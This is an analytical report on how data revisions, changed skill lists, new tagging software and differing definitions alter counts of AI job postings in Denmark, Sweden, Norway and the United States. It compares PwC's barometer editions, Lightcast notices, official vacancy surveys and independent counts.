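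## How much of the change in Nordic AI postings comes from changes in the data?

The number of AI jobs that Swedish employers advertised in 2022 can no longer change. If a publisher gives one figure for that year in 2025 and another in 2026, demand for AI workers cannot explain the difference. Comparing two editions of the same report therefore shows how much changes in the data alone can alter the count, although it doesn't show which edition is more accurate.

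PwC's barometer allows this comparison. PwC publishes it every year, with a separate document for each country, and recalculates the figures for earlier years each time. The 2025 edition, *The Fearless Future*, has data up to 2024, and the 2026 edition, *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era*, has data up to 2025. Both use Lightcast's postings.

### The same years in two editions

The table contains every national AI figure that appears for the same year in the charts or text of both PwC editions. PwC rounded most of the older counts to the nearest thousand, so the percentages in the last column are approximate, especially for Norway. The 2026 edition doesn't give Sweden's AI share for 2024, but its figures of 26,000 AI postings out of 1,290,874 make the share 2.0%.

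| Country and year | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark 2024, AI share | 2.9% | 2.1% | −28% |
| Sweden 2018, AI postings | 7,000 | 6,000 | −14% |
| Sweden 2019 | 11,000 | 10,000 | −9% |
| Sweden 2020 | 14,000 | 10,000 | −29% |
| Sweden 2021 | 31,000 | 19,000 | −39% |
| Sweden 2022 | 41,000 | 26,000 | −37% |
| Sweden 2023 | 31,000 | 26,000 | −16% |
| Sweden 2024 | 30,000 | 26,000 | −13% |
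| Sweden 2024, AI share | 2.3% | 2.0% | −13% |
| Norway 2021, AI postings | 6,000 | 4,400 | −27% |
| Norway 2022 | 5,000 | 3,900 | −22% |
| Norway 2023 | 5,000 | 3,400 | −32% |
| Norway 2024 | 4,000 | 3,100 | −23% |
| Norway 2024, AI share | 1.3% | 0.8–0.9% | −31% to −38% |

The revision lowered every figure, but by different percentages, so it also changed the trends. The Swedish cuts range from 9% to 39% and are largest for 2021 and 2022. In the older series, Swedish AI postings peaked in 2022 and then fell by 27% in two years. PwC's 2025 edition attributed this decline in demand for AI skills to a weakening labour market. In the newer series, published a year later, postings stayed at about 26,000 from 2022 to 2024.

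Norway's AI posting counts fell between 2021 and 2024 in both editions, by about a third in the older one and by 30% in the newer one. PwC's commentary is harder to follow. Under a heading about demand that "continues to rise", PwC wrote in 2025 that the AI share had declined every year since 2021, and two bullet points later that it had "increased slightly". In the 2026 edition, PwC describes the share as steady.

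These differences matter most to someone who appends the new figure to last year's edition. The Danish share would then seem to rise by a tenth, from 2.9% in 2024 to 3.2% in 2025. Within the 2026 edition it rises by about half, from 2.1%. Swedish AI postings would seem to grow by 43%, compared with 65% within the new edition, and Norway's steady share would seem to fall by about a third. Growth should be calculated within a single edition, but even that result is provisional, because the 2025 figures have appeared in only one edition. The Swedish count for 2022 fell by more than a third at its next revision.

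### Possible causes of the revisions

PwC does not explain in its country documents why the figures for past years changed. Lightcast may have dropped a common term from its AI skill list or tightened its tagging, which would lower the AI count but not the total. It may have removed more postings as duplicates, which could affect AI postings more than others. Or its sources may have changed. Losing a technology job board would lower the AI count, while adding a large general job board would lower the AI share but barely change the count.

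The 2025 edition counted 30,000 Swedish AI postings in 2024, or 2.3% of all postings, which implies a total of about 1.30 million (between 1.26 and 1.36 million, given the rounding). The 2026 edition gives a total of 1.29 million. The total for 2024 therefore barely changed between editions, while the number of AI postings fell by 10–16%. A change in the skill list or the tagging would fit this pattern best, but other explanations are possible. For example, new sources could have replaced postings that Lightcast removed as duplicates. The same comparison isn't possible for 2021 and 2022, when AI postings were revised down by more than twice as much, because the 2025 edition gives no share for those years.

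In Norway, the AI count for 2024 fell by about a quarter and the AI share by about a third. The total number of postings therefore probably grew, which suggests that sources were added and that fewer postings were tagged as AI. This is only a guess, because the older count is coarsely rounded.

PwC also changed the label of the Danish series, from postings that require "advanced AI skills" in the 2025 edition to "AI related skills" in the 2026 edition. A narrower definition in the 2025 edition would make the two series incomparable, but it cannot explain the revision, because it should give a lower share and the older share is higher. The 2025 label was probably loose wording, since the vertical axis of the same chart is labelled "AI related skills".

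To separate these causes, an analyst would need the individual postings in the Lightcast data behind both editions, and would have to match them one by one to see which had disappeared and which had lost their AI tag. A Lightcast customer who kept an old download could do this, but it cannot be done from PwC's documents alone.

### Danish growth that cannot be demand

The Danish figures have a more basic problem, visible within a single edition. The 2026 edition divides occupations into four groups by AI exposure. In 2025 the most exposed group had 25.9 postings for every one in 2018, and the least exposed group had 32.6. The older edition shows Danish AI postings rising 87-fold, from 263 in 2018 to 23,000 in 2024, which PwC described as "strong demand growth".

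The official comparison is the vacancy survey of private employers by Denmark's statistical office, Danmarks Statistik. The table combines three of its releases, *Ledige stillinger 4. kvt. 2018* (2019), *Ledige stillinger 1. kvt. 2025* (2025) and *Ledige stillinger 3. kvt. 2025* (2025). The figure for the last quarter of 2025 comes from *Denmark Job Vacancies* on Trading Economics, a website that republishes official statistics.

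| Denmark | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies open in the private sector, average of four quarters | 34,300 | 52,100 | 50,500 |
| The same, relative to 2018 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All postings relative to 2018 (PwC, 2026 edition) | 1 | not given | 25.9 to 32.6 |
| AI postings (PwC, 2025 edition) | 263 | 23,000 | not covered |

Official vacancies grew by about half, while PwC's count of postings rose 26-fold. Even at their peak of 73,559, in the second quarter of 2022, official vacancies were only a little more than twice the 2018 average. The survey counts jobs open at a given time and PwC counts new postings over a period, so the two need not grow at the same rate, but that difference is far too small to account for this. It could explain the gap only if employers had begun filling vacancies about 18 times faster, so that a job that used to stay open for six weeks closed in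 little more than two days. The survey also leaves out the public sector, but no plausible rise in public recruitment would make up the difference.

A rough calculation indicates that the early data are very incomplete. In the 2025 edition, 23,000 AI postings were 2.9% of the total, which implies about 790,000 Danish postings in 2024. If the 2025 total was similar, dividing by 26 to 33 gives between 24,000 and 31,000 postings for the whole of 2018. Private employers had more vacancies than that open on an average day that year. If we again assume that a vacancy stays open for six weeks, they had about 300,000 over the year, so Lightcast held perhaps one posting for every ten vacancies. By 2024 it held more than one and a half postings for each private-sector vacancy. The calculation mixes two editions, and the true ratios may be quite different, but coverage clearly changed a great deal.

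Most of the 87-fold increase in AI postings must therefore come from Lightcast collecting more advertisements. On these rough numbers, the 263 AI postings in 2018 were about 1% of that year's total, so the AI share would have nearly tripled by 2024. Even that tripling is doubtful, because Lightcast had few sources in 2018 and many in 2024, and the mix of jobs they carried may have been very different.

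PwC did recognise some limits. The 2025 Danish document lists measures that PwC withheld, some because insufficient data made them potentially misleading, but it still reports growth rates since 2019 of between 621% and 824%. The 2026 Danish document adds a note warning that postings are not equivalent to official vacancies and may represent a ceiling on demand, with true demand somewhere between the two. For Denmark, that range runs from 1.5 to 26 times the 2018 level, which is too wide to be useful. The 2026 Swedish and Norwegian documents do not include the note, though their totals look much more plausible. In Sweden, the most and least exposed groups both have about 1.6 times as many postings as in 2018, and in Norway the corresponding figures are 0.6 and 0.7 times the 2021 level.

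The official Danish series has also changed. Between May and November 2025, Danmarks Statistik lowered its figures for the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025 by between 1% and 2%, much smaller revisions than those in PwC's editions. A larger break came in 2026, when the office added more industries and the public sector. According to its English page, *Job vacancies*, the sample of private workplaces rose from about 7,000 to 9,000. Public vacancies come mainly from the public job site Jobnet. Danmarks Statistik (2026) reported 68,400 vacancies for the first quarter under the wider definition. Trading Economics lists that figure directly after the previous quarter's 45,766, so vacancies appear to rise by almost half in three months.

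*AI & et arbejdsmarked i bevægelse* (2026), by the technology industry association IT-Branchen, analyses advertisements on the Danish job site Jobindex. IT advertisements rose 23.6%, from 16,268 in 2024 to 20,114 in 2025, but remained below their 2021–2022 level. Jobindex labelled 12.3% of the 2025 advertisements as AI and machine learning. IT recruitment in Denmark therefore picked up in the same year that PwC reports a jump in the AI share. However, PwC's original count of 23,000 AI postings for 2024 exceeds the total number of IT advertisements on Jobindex that year. Jobindex is only one site, and AI postings also occur outside IT, but a gap of this size suggests a good deal of duplication or loose tagging in Lightcast's data. IT-Branchen could not remove duplicates from its own data, and it warns that more detailed tagging in recent years may exaggerate the shift towards AI.

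### Lightcast's published revisions

Lightcast announces some changes to its data in advance and estimates their effect on each country. When it added national-level postings to its global dataset in February 2025, it estimated that the count of new postings would rise in Denmark by 45% for 2020, 43% for 2021, 37% for 2022, 30% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The estimates for Sweden were 31%, 34%, 39%, 24% and 28% for the same years.

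The revision added a different percentage of postings each year, so it changed growth as well as levels. If Lightcast had originally counted 100 Danish postings in both 2023 and 2024, the revised counts would be 130 and 144, which is growth of 11% instead of zero. In Sweden the revision added 39% for 2022 but only 24% for 2023, which lowers the ratio of 2023 to 2022 postings by 11%.

In January 2026 Lightcast added more national sources. It estimated that this would raise Swedish postings by 4% for 2024 and 7% for 2025, and Danish postings by 9% for 2025. It gave no increase for Danish postings in 2024. Lightcast confirmed in a maintenance notice that the changes cover only 2024 and 2025, so the data for earlier years stayed the same.

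The next table shows how each revision changes year-on-year growth. A figure of +11% means the revised growth factor is 1.11 times the old one.

| Growth in | Denmark, February 2025 | Denmark, January 2026 | Sweden, February 2025 | Sweden, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −1% | none | +2% | none |
| 2022 | −4% | none | +4% | none |
| 2023 | −5% | none | −11% | none |
| 2024 | +11% | none | +3% | +4% |
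| 2025 | not covered | +9% | not covered | +3% |

Lightcast told customers in January 2026 that absolute volumes might shift but that "year-over-year trend lines remain consistent with previous analyses". Its estimates do not support this for every country. The revision added no postings for Brazil in 2024 but 30% in 2025. Denmark's 9% is smaller but could still turn a fall of 5% into a rise of nearly 4%. Together, the two revisions raise the ratio of Danish postings in 2025 to those in 2023 by about 21%, while official private-sector vacancies fell slightly between 2024 and 2025. The claim is closer to true for Sweden, where the January 2026 revision changes the ratio of 2025 to 2024 postings by only 3%. PwC puts growth in total Swedish postings in 2025 at 8.3%, but if its data include the revision, growth without it would have been about 5%.

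Lightcast was more cautious in February 2025, when it promised consistency only in rankings. A revision can change growth considerably without changing rankings, so the uneven Danish additions don't contradict that promise.

A revision that changes growth may also make the data more accurate. If Lightcast had missed a large part of the Danish market in 2024 because a website blocked its programs, adding 44% would fill the gap, and the earlier, lower growth figure would have been wrong. The estimates show how strongly growth depends on the choice of sources, but not which version is better. The January 2026 change is more suspect because it raised only the last two years. Unless the new sources had no earlier advertisements, it creates a jump between 2023 and 2024 in Sweden and between 2024 and 2025 in Denmark.

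In January 2024, Lightcast also expected new data collection rules to reduce postings for six countries, including Sweden and Denmark, but its notice, *Lightcast Postings (Global)*, gives no figures. Adopting the 60-day window for duplicates lowered the all-time count by 0.9% for Denmark and 2.2% for Sweden, according to a separate Lightcast notice. In October 2026, Lightcast released a major update to its skill list with a new category for AI and machine learning, according to its *Analyst Platform Changelog*. If PwC uses the new list for its next barometer, the Nordic figures may change again.

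Because of these revisions, the results of older checks of the data, good or bad, may not apply to the current figures for the same years. The OECD benchmark by Vermeulen and Gutierrez Amaros used Swedish postings for 2019–2022, and Lightcast has since raised its Swedish counts for 2020, 2021 and 2022 by 31% to 39%.

### Do these revisions explain the difference between PwC's editions?

The February 2025 revision could explain the fall in Denmark's AI share for 2024. If PwC had extracted its data for the 2025 edition before the revision, and if the added postings contained almost no AI jobs, the share would have fallen from 2.9% to 2.0% (2.9 divided by 1.44), close to the 2.1% in the new edition.

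The Swedish data count against this explanation. Lightcast added an estimated 28% to Swedish postings for 2024, but PwC's Swedish total stayed at roughly 1.3 million between the editions. Either the 2025 edition already included the new sources, or PwC's data were not affected, or something else removed about as many postings as Lightcast had added. If PwC extracted the data for both countries at the same time, the new sources are unlikely to explain the lower Danish share. Lightcast also reported that all other data elements changed proportionally, which would have left AI shares nearly the same.

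PwC probably uses a different extract from the one described in Lightcast's notices. According to Lightcast's *Global Data Release Notes*, Denmark and Sweden joined its global dataset in February 2024, but Norway was not among the 41 countries covered by August 2025. Neither the February 2025 nor the January 2026 notice gives an estimate for Norway. PwC's 2025 edition nevertheless includes Norwegian figures from 2021 onwards, so at least part of its data came from outside that dataset. Lightcast's estimates therefore show how large revisions can be, but subtracting them from PwC's figures would not give a corrected series.

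### A Norwegian count from another source

Kompetansebehovsutvalget, Norway's committee on skill needs, counted AI jobs independently of Lightcast in *KI-relaterte ord i stillingsutlysninger* (2026). It searched the text of vacancies that the labour agency Nav had recorded from 2018 to 2024, including those advertised in the media, using the same list of AI terms for every year. It counted positions, so an advertisement for five jobs counts five times. It left out 2020 because a new IT system at Nav had made that year's figures too low.

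The committee found that AI terms appeared in vacancies for 0.92% of positions in 2024. That is close to the 0.8–0.9% in PwC's 2026 edition and well below the 1.3% in the 2025 edition, so the revision seems to have brought PwC's share closer to an independent estimate. But the committee's count nearly doubled from its lowest point in 2023 to 2024, from just over 2,300 positions to almost 4,500, while PwC's count of AI postings fell. The drop was from 3,400 to 3,100 in PwC's newer series and from 5,000 to 4,000 in the older one.

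Some of the growth the committee found reflects a general increase in vacancies, but the AI share also rose. The committee read 135 advertisements by hand and found that the terms always referred to AI. After weighting the results, it estimated that AI was part of the job itself for 82% of the positions, so false matches can't explain the doubling. Lightcast may have missed the rise because the Norwegian abbreviation "KI" grew particularly strongly, and software that handles Norwegian poorly could overlook it. Counts of positions and postings can also differ if a few employers advertise many jobs at once. Whatever the reason, PwC's finding that Norwegian AI hiring "has remained steady" does not hold in Nav's data for 2024.

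### Swedish register advertisements

The independent series for Sweden comes from Platsbanken. TechSverige's *AI och arbetsmarknaden* (2026), published in January and the source of the industry association's later figures, searched advertisements from 2016 to 2024 for ten Swedish terms and their English equivalents, such as "maskininlärning" and "machine learning". It used the employment service's text-analysis tool and a list of synonyms. It counted each term at most once per advertisement, so an advertisement with two different AI terms counts twice. The report found 2,676 mentions in 2024, 328% more than in 2016.

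In June 2026 TechSverige added 8,157 mentions for 2025 and reported a 231% increase since 2022, which implies about 2,460 mentions in 2022. The update raised the total for 2016–2024 by only 27 mentions, or about 0.1%, from 18,073 in the January report to 18,100 (the new total of 26,257 minus the 2025 figure).

| Sweden | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Change 2022–2024 | Change 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
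| AI mentions in Platsbanken (TechSverige) | about 2,460 | 2,676 | 8,157 | +9% | +205% |
| AI postings (PwC, 2025 edition) | 41,000 | 30,000 | not covered | −27% | not covered |
| AI postings (PwC, 2026 edition) | 26,000 | 26,000 | 43,000 | 0% | +65% |

The register and PwC's newer edition both show little change between 2022 and 2024 and a sharp rise in 2025. Neither shows the fall that PwC reported in its older edition. This makes it more likely that the fall was an artefact of the data, and that advertisements mentioning AI really did become more common in 2025. The two sources are not completely separate, because Lightcast collects from national job boards and may well copy advertisements from Platsbanken. But the employment service's tool processes the text independently of Lightcast's software.

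AI mentions in the register tripled in 2025, while PwC's count rose by about two thirds. The levels are also far apart. TechSverige found an AI term in 23,025 of the 7.3 million advertisements over the ten years. The 8,157 mentions in 2025 correspond to about 7,000 advertisements, or roughly 1% of an average year's total, compared with PwC's 3.1%. Part of the gap comes from coverage, since private technology firms don't have to use the register. The search terms also differ. Lightcast's list has hundreds of skills, whereas TechSverige's has no entry for ChatGPT, generative AI or language models, so it finds advertisements asking for such tools only if they also contain a broader term.

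The tripling itself is also open to doubt. "Machine learning" and "big data" made up 97% of all AI mentions in technology jobs between 2016 and 2024, which leaves at most 3% for "AI", "artificial intelligence" and all other terms. That share is implausibly low for software developer advertisements in 2023 and 2024, especially since "AI" was already one of the two most common terms in the Norwegian data in 2018. The Swedish tool was probably missing many advertisements that contained only the word "AI". If the employment service updated the tool before TechSverige ran the 2025 search, part of the jump would come from better recognition. The total for earlier years barely changed, so an update to the whole archive is unlikely, but an update could have affected only new advertisements. A breakdown of the 2025 mentions by search term would show whether "AI" accounts for the increase.

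## Can new words and new skill lists raise the count on their own?

AI mentions in Sweden's public register tripled in 2025, and part of the increase may have come from software getting better at recognising the word "AI". Lightcast's counts can also change when the company adds skills to its AI list or replaces the software that tags them, and when employers change how they write advertisements. Any of these changes can raise the AI posting share even if employers keep recruiting the same people.

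### A longer list of skills

Lightcast supplies the job postings data for the AI Index, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes. According to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), this year's update to the skill list added 24 skills and a new cluster for agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The list now has 10 clusters and more than 300 skills.

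In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), postings with a skill from the new agentic cluster made up 0.23% of US postings in 2025, and AI postings of all kinds made up 2.56%. The cluster would therefore have added 9% of the AI total if none of its postings had named any other AI skill. Its real contribution must be smaller, because the cluster includes ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which were already on the list under generative AI, and because advertisements for agentic work will often mention artificial intelligence as well.

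*Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025) had put the US share for 2024 at 1.79%, so the published figure rose by 0.77 points in a year. The new cluster can explain less than a third of that rise. The broadest cluster, which Lightcast calls "artificial intelligence", grew from 0.94% to 1.70% of postings, while machine learning, a more technical cluster, grew only from 0.92% to 0.99%. Most of the growth therefore came from the vaguest terms, which employers can most easily use without wanting a particular skill.

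The new cluster also makes trends within the list easy to misread. In Stanford HAI's charts, the number of US postings for ChatGPT, conversational AI and chatbot rose from 2024 to 2025, with ChatGPT going from 5,535 to 14,376. Lightcast reports that all three "saw a decrease" over the same period, but only their share of the agentic cluster fell, because the cluster roughly quadrupled. Postings that mention "agentic AI" rose from 151 to 16,541.

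### The same year in two editions

The AI Index charts label each country's share only for the latest year, so no country's figure for the same year appears in both editions. Both editions do give 2024 figures for US industries, and the table shows seven of the 15.

| US industry | 2024 share, 2025 edition | 2024 share, 2026 edition | Revision | Growth to 2025 within the 2026 edition | Growth to 2025 across editions |
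|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 9.33% | 7.82% | −16% | +69% | +42% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 5.25% | 4.41% | −16% | +47% | +24% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.76% | 3.27% | −13% | +63% | +42% |
| Manufacturing | 3.75% | 3.35% | −11% | +39% | +24% |
| Education | 2.05% | 2.03% | −1% | +19% | +18% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 0.82% | 0.81% | −1% | +55% | +54% |
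| Waste management and administrative support | 0.48% | 0.35% | −27% | +31% | −4% |

The new edition lowered the 2024 share in all 15 industries, typically by about 11%. A longer skill list can only add AI postings, so something else must have lowered the share by more than the new skills raised it. The counts for individual skills barely changed. The number of 2024 postings that mention generative AI was revised from 66,635 to 65,557, and the number that mention large language models from 19,562 to 19,045, falls of 2% to 3%. Lightcast may have added ordinary postings to the total, or it may have dropped or tightened other terms. Its documentation elsewhere refers to over 350 AI skills, and it now cites about 300 for the AI Index, but both numbers are too imprecise to show which happened.

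Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that past counts may differ from earlier versions, and repeats Lightcast's assurance that year-over-year trends remain consistent. But comparing the old figure with the new one gives growth of 42% instead of 69% in the information industry, and a small decline instead of growth in waste management.

Our World in Data republishes the national series, and its 2025 version covered 2014 to 2024. In April 2026 it released a version for 2014 to 2025 under the same title. In the newer notes, it explains that the skill list changes every year, a point missing from the older notes. The next version is due in April 2027, after Lightcast's overhaul of its skill list in October 2026.

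### What fixed and updated lists get wrong

Lightcast has a good reason to extend its skill list. US postings that mention LangGraph, a tool for building AI agents, rose from 194 to 4,294 in a year. A list frozen in 2022 would miss all of these postings except those that also named an older skill. As new words replaced old ones, a frozen list could show falling demand while employers were hiring more. TechSverige's ten search terms for Sweden, which leave out ChatGPT and generative AI, have this weakness.

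An updated list tends to overstate growth instead. Lightcast applies new terms to old advertisements too, which avoids a sudden jump in the year of the update. But a new term matches almost nothing in old text, because the tool did not exist or employers had another name for similar work. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) describes agentic skills as having "effectively started from scratch". Providers also tend to add a word once it has become popular, so nearly all the added words have already grown steeply.

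In a hypothetical example, a country has a million job postings a year, and employers advertise for 10,000 AI specialists in each of two years. In the first year, all 10,000 of these postings mention machine learning. In the second, 8,000 still do, and the other 2,000 mention only agentic AI. Another 3,000 postings, for office jobs, now ask for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

| What the analyst counts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
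|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list (machine learning only) | 10,000 | 8,000 | −20% |
| Updated list (adds agentic AI and Copilot) | 10,000 | 13,000 | +30% |
| AI specialists that employers want | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |

The 3,000 office jobs are errors in a measure of demand for AI specialists, but they may be the most useful part of the data for tracking AI adoption, and the updated list is better for that purpose. Even then, the 30% overstates the change if those offices already used Copilot in the first year but didn't mention it in their postings.

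### New tagging software for five languages

The AI Index footnote about revisions to past figures links to Lightcast's notice about its November 2025 tagging model for German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch. The new model may well be more accurate, as Lightcast expects, but the 2026 edition probably compares countries whose advertisements were tagged by different software.

The next table compares each country's 2024 share in the 2025 edition with its 2025 share in the 2026 edition. The last column reflects both real growth and every revision made between the two editions.

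| Country | 2024 share (2025 edition) | 2025 share (2026 edition) | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.79% | 2.56% | +43% |
| United Kingdom | 1.26% | 1.93% | +53% |
| Australia | 1.14% | 1.78% | +56% |
| Sweden | 1.31% | 2.77% | +111% |
| Spain | 1.24% | 3.31% | +167% |
| Italy | 0.87% | 1.33% | +53% |
| Germany | 1.15% | 1.13% | −2% |
| France | 1.10% | 0.99% | −10% |
| Netherlands | 1.25% | 1.04% | −17% |
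| Austria | 1.06% | 0.84% | −21% |

In New Zealand and Singapore, where most advertisements are also in English, the share rose by 47% and 43%, close to the rises in the first three countries in the table. Canada is the exception, with a rise of 113%. Where the new model applies, the changes range from a fall of 21% in Austria to a rise of 167% in Spain, and in Chile the share nearly quadrupled. Demand for AI skills is unlikely to have fallen in Germany, France and the Netherlands while rising by about half in Britain. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the number of job titles containing "AI" had risen sharply since 2023 in all three continental countries.

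Besides the new model, added sources may have lowered the AI share. In January 2026 Lightcast added national sources, which raised its Dutch postings by an estimated 30%. If none of the added advertisements were for AI jobs, that alone would lower the Dutch share by 23%. But Austria's share fell the most, and Austria does not appear in Lightcast's table of volume changes. The evidence therefore points to the new tagging model, at least for Austria.

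Spain's high share of AI postings in Lightcast's data looks doubtful. It is the highest of the large European countries and almost three times Germany's. In Indeed's data for early 2026, Germany is well ahead, with "AI" in 4.2% of distinct job titles compared with 2.3% in Spain. Counting job titles is not the same as counting postings, but the ranking should not reverse so completely if both methods measured the same demand.

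Lightcast's new method does not yet cover any Nordic language, though the company expects to extend it to more languages later. Until then, it is risky to compare the Nordic countries with Germany, France or the Netherlands. Sweden's AI share was 14% higher than Germany's in the older edition and almost two and a half times as high in the newer one. An unknown part of that gap comes from a change in how Lightcast reads German, so it could easily be mistaken for a Swedish lead in AI.

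Comparisons with Britain or the United States avoid this problem because the update did not cover English. It also doesn't affect comparisons among Sweden, Denmark and Norway, although the older software may handle their languages unequally, as the Norwegian abbreviation "KI" suggests. When Lightcast extends the model to these languages, the three countries' shares could suddenly rise or fall, and the results for Spain and Austria suggest that the direction can't be assumed in advance.

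Estimates from Lightcast's data differ even for the same country and year. The AI Index put the AI share of Swedish job postings in 2024 at 1.31%, while two editions of PwC's report put it at 2.3% and 2.0%. Sweden is the only Nordic country in the AI Index series, so Danish and Norwegian figures cannot be checked against it.

### Mentions and requirements

Descriptions of Lightcast's rule for identifying AI postings differ. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025) defines an AI posting as one that "requires at least one skill in AI", while Our World in Data's 2025 notes refer to a posting that "mentions" one. Software that looks for skill names in text can show that a posting mentions a skill, but the count does not record whether the employer would reject an applicant who lacks it.

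Lightcast, which sells the data, has also made stronger claims about what new AI skills in job postings mean. In 2025 it wrote that a new AI skill in job descriptions is "often a sign" of a real commitment by the company. In 2026 it wrote that new skills in postings indicate real, strategic investment, but it gave no new evidence for the stronger wording.

In Indeed's study of AI keywords, only about half the mentions concerned building AI or working with it directly. This is the best available evidence against treating every mention as a requirement. Indeed later examined job titles because the body of an advertisement can mention AI for reasons unrelated to the role. An employer that puts AI in the title probably considers it central to the job.

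By that stricter test, AI is still spreading. Indeed counted a job title as "AI-touched" when at least five postings under it in a quarter mentioned AI in the employer's own words. In the United States, the number of such titles fell from 264 in early 2022 to 159 a year later, then rose to 822 by early 2026, or 8.3% of all titles. About 63% of the AI-touched titles were outside technology. A longer skill list could not have produced this rise, because Indeed searched for the same few terms throughout.

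Fashion can affect job titles too. One of Indeed's examples, "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included", advertises software that the agency supplies as a perk. The title suggests that the agency has adopted AI, but not that it wants an agent with AI skills. Indeed acknowledges that some employers may add AI to a title to look innovative to candidates.

Legal notices can add mentions too. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to say in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The notice has nothing to do with the skills the job needs. Suppose that Ontario accounts for two fifths of Canadian postings, that half of those carry the notice and that tagging software wrongly counts one notice in ten as a skill. Canada's AI share would rise by 2 percentage points from its 2025 level of 3.0%. Lightcast's software checks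 the words around a term and may make far fewer errors, but a sudden Canadian rise in 2026 would be a reason to read the advertisements. Warnings telling applicants not to write their cover letters with AI could be miscounted in the same way.

Employers who draft advertisements with a language model could add mentions of AI without meaning to. A model asked to write an advertisement for a marketing assistant may include "familiarity with AI tools" because similar advertisements do. If the manager leaves the line in, the posting counts as an AI job, although nobody at the firm decided to require the skill. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the share of US postings that mention AI rose during 2025 from 8.4% to 14.9% in marketing and from 4.4% to 8.8% in human resources. It is unknown how much of that growth comes from drafting software, and a real change in these jobs could produce the same figures.

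The AI Index also includes a LinkedIn measure that does not depend on the text of advertisements. It tracks how often members with AI skills or AI jobs move to a new employer, relative to hiring of all members. In 2025 this ratio fell by 11.6% in Sweden and rose by 9.0% in the United States. Yet Sweden's AI posting share more than doubled between the two editions of the same report. The two Swedish figures can both be right if employers put AI into advertisements for ordinary jobs and then hired people who do not list AI skills on their profiles. LinkedIn's figures depend on what members write about themselves, so they are no more reliable than the postings, but they make it harder to interpret the rise in Swedish postings as a surge in the hiring of AI specialists.

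### Four American figures for 2025

The United States has several independent counts for the same year, and they differ by a factor of five.

| Source | Advertisements | What counts as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed Hiring Lab | On Indeed's site | Any of a set of keywords, including "data science" | 4.2% (December 2025) |
| Stanford HAI | Lightcast's, from job boards and employers' sites | At least one skill from Lightcast's list | 2.56% |
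| University of Maryland | LinkUp's, from employers' own sites | A language model judges that the job requires AI skills | 1.13% |
| Rathinam and Kinoshita | Lightcast's | The duties contribute directly to building AI systems | 0.8% |

The lowest figure is the most informative because it uses the same data supplier as the AI Index and changes only the definition. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, aims to count only jobs that help to build AI systems. Experts first read 1,023 advertisements, paying particular attention to the duties, and marked 230 as AI development. The researchers turned those judgements into more than 60 rules, used the rules to label another 50,000 advertisements, and trained a classifier on the result.

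The classifier found 331,445 postings for 2025. The AI Index figures imply just under a million, since California's 170,881 AI postings were 17.18% of the national total. So about two thirds of the postings that Lightcast's list counts as AI are not for jobs building AI. Many of them probably ask people to use AI tools, and others only mention AI. Job titles are also a poor guide, since the classifier accepted 94% of postings for machine learning engineers but only 52% of those for data scientists.

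In a test on 108 advertisements, the classifier found 43 of the 45 development jobs and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63. The test sample had a far higher share of AI jobs than the labour market does, and its rate of false flags cannot hold for all postings, or the classifier would have flagged millions. The definition still affects the count far more than any plausible classifier error. An older method from the same centre, which counted whole occupations, found 80 million AI postings between 2010 and early 2026, while the new one finds 1.6 million.

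The 1.13% comes from University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026), which summarises the university's research with LinkUp on 155 million US postings since 2018. The researchers filter the postings with a language model trained for the purpose. University of Maryland's *UMD-LinkUp AI Maps Transforms AI Job Tracking with Groundbreaking Approach* (2024) reports that the model is over 90% accurate against manual checks, and claims that keyword methods in earlier research produced up to 70% false positives. The 70% claim comes from a press release promoting the tool and does not name Lightcast.

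For the two series to agree, Maryland's model would have to exclude 56% of the postings that Lightcast counts. Rathinam and Kinoshita's stricter definition excludes about 67%, so a difference in definition is enough to explain the gap. Differences in where the postings come from probably matter less. The employers missing from LinkUp are often small firms that seldom recruit AI specialists, which should raise LinkUp's AI share, but LinkUp also has fewer duplicates of remote computing jobs, which should lower it.

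Maryland's growth figure needs more caution than its 2025 figure. The university reports a fourfold increase from 0.28% of postings in 2022. But LinkUp's *AI Jobs* (2026), which summarises the same research, gives 34,272 AI postings out of 6,988,023 in the first quarter of 2022, or 0.49%. The University of Maryland's *Diffusion of AI Jobs Across Sectors* (2025) gives 29,509 AI postings for the fourth quarter, which is at least 0.42% because total postings had fallen since their first-quarter peak. For the whole year to average 0.28%, the two middle quarters would have to be close to 0.1%, which is implausible. Measured from the quarterly figures, the share rose to about two and a half times its 2022 level by 2025.

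## Do AI postings and surveyed AI use rise together?

Counts of AI postings in the United States for the same year differ by a factor of five, and none of them shows whether the employer uses AI. Surveys ask employers about this, so if postings track adoption, postings and surveyed use should rise in the same countries and years. The evidence from Denmark and Sweden partly fits this pattern. In Norway, the share of firms using AI roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, but the AI share of job postings in PwC's data did not change.

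### What the statistical offices ask

European statistical offices ask enterprises with at least ten employees about AI in a survey on information technology. A firm counts as an AI user if it reports using at least one technology from a list. Statistics Norway's *Use of artificial intelligence technology, by employed and industry* (2025) lists eight: analysing written text; recognising speech; generating language; generating pictures, video or sound; recognising images; machine learning for data analysis; automating workflows or decisions; and machines that move on their own. A firm where one person summarises documents with a chatbot can therefore count the same as one that has rebuilt its production around machine learning.

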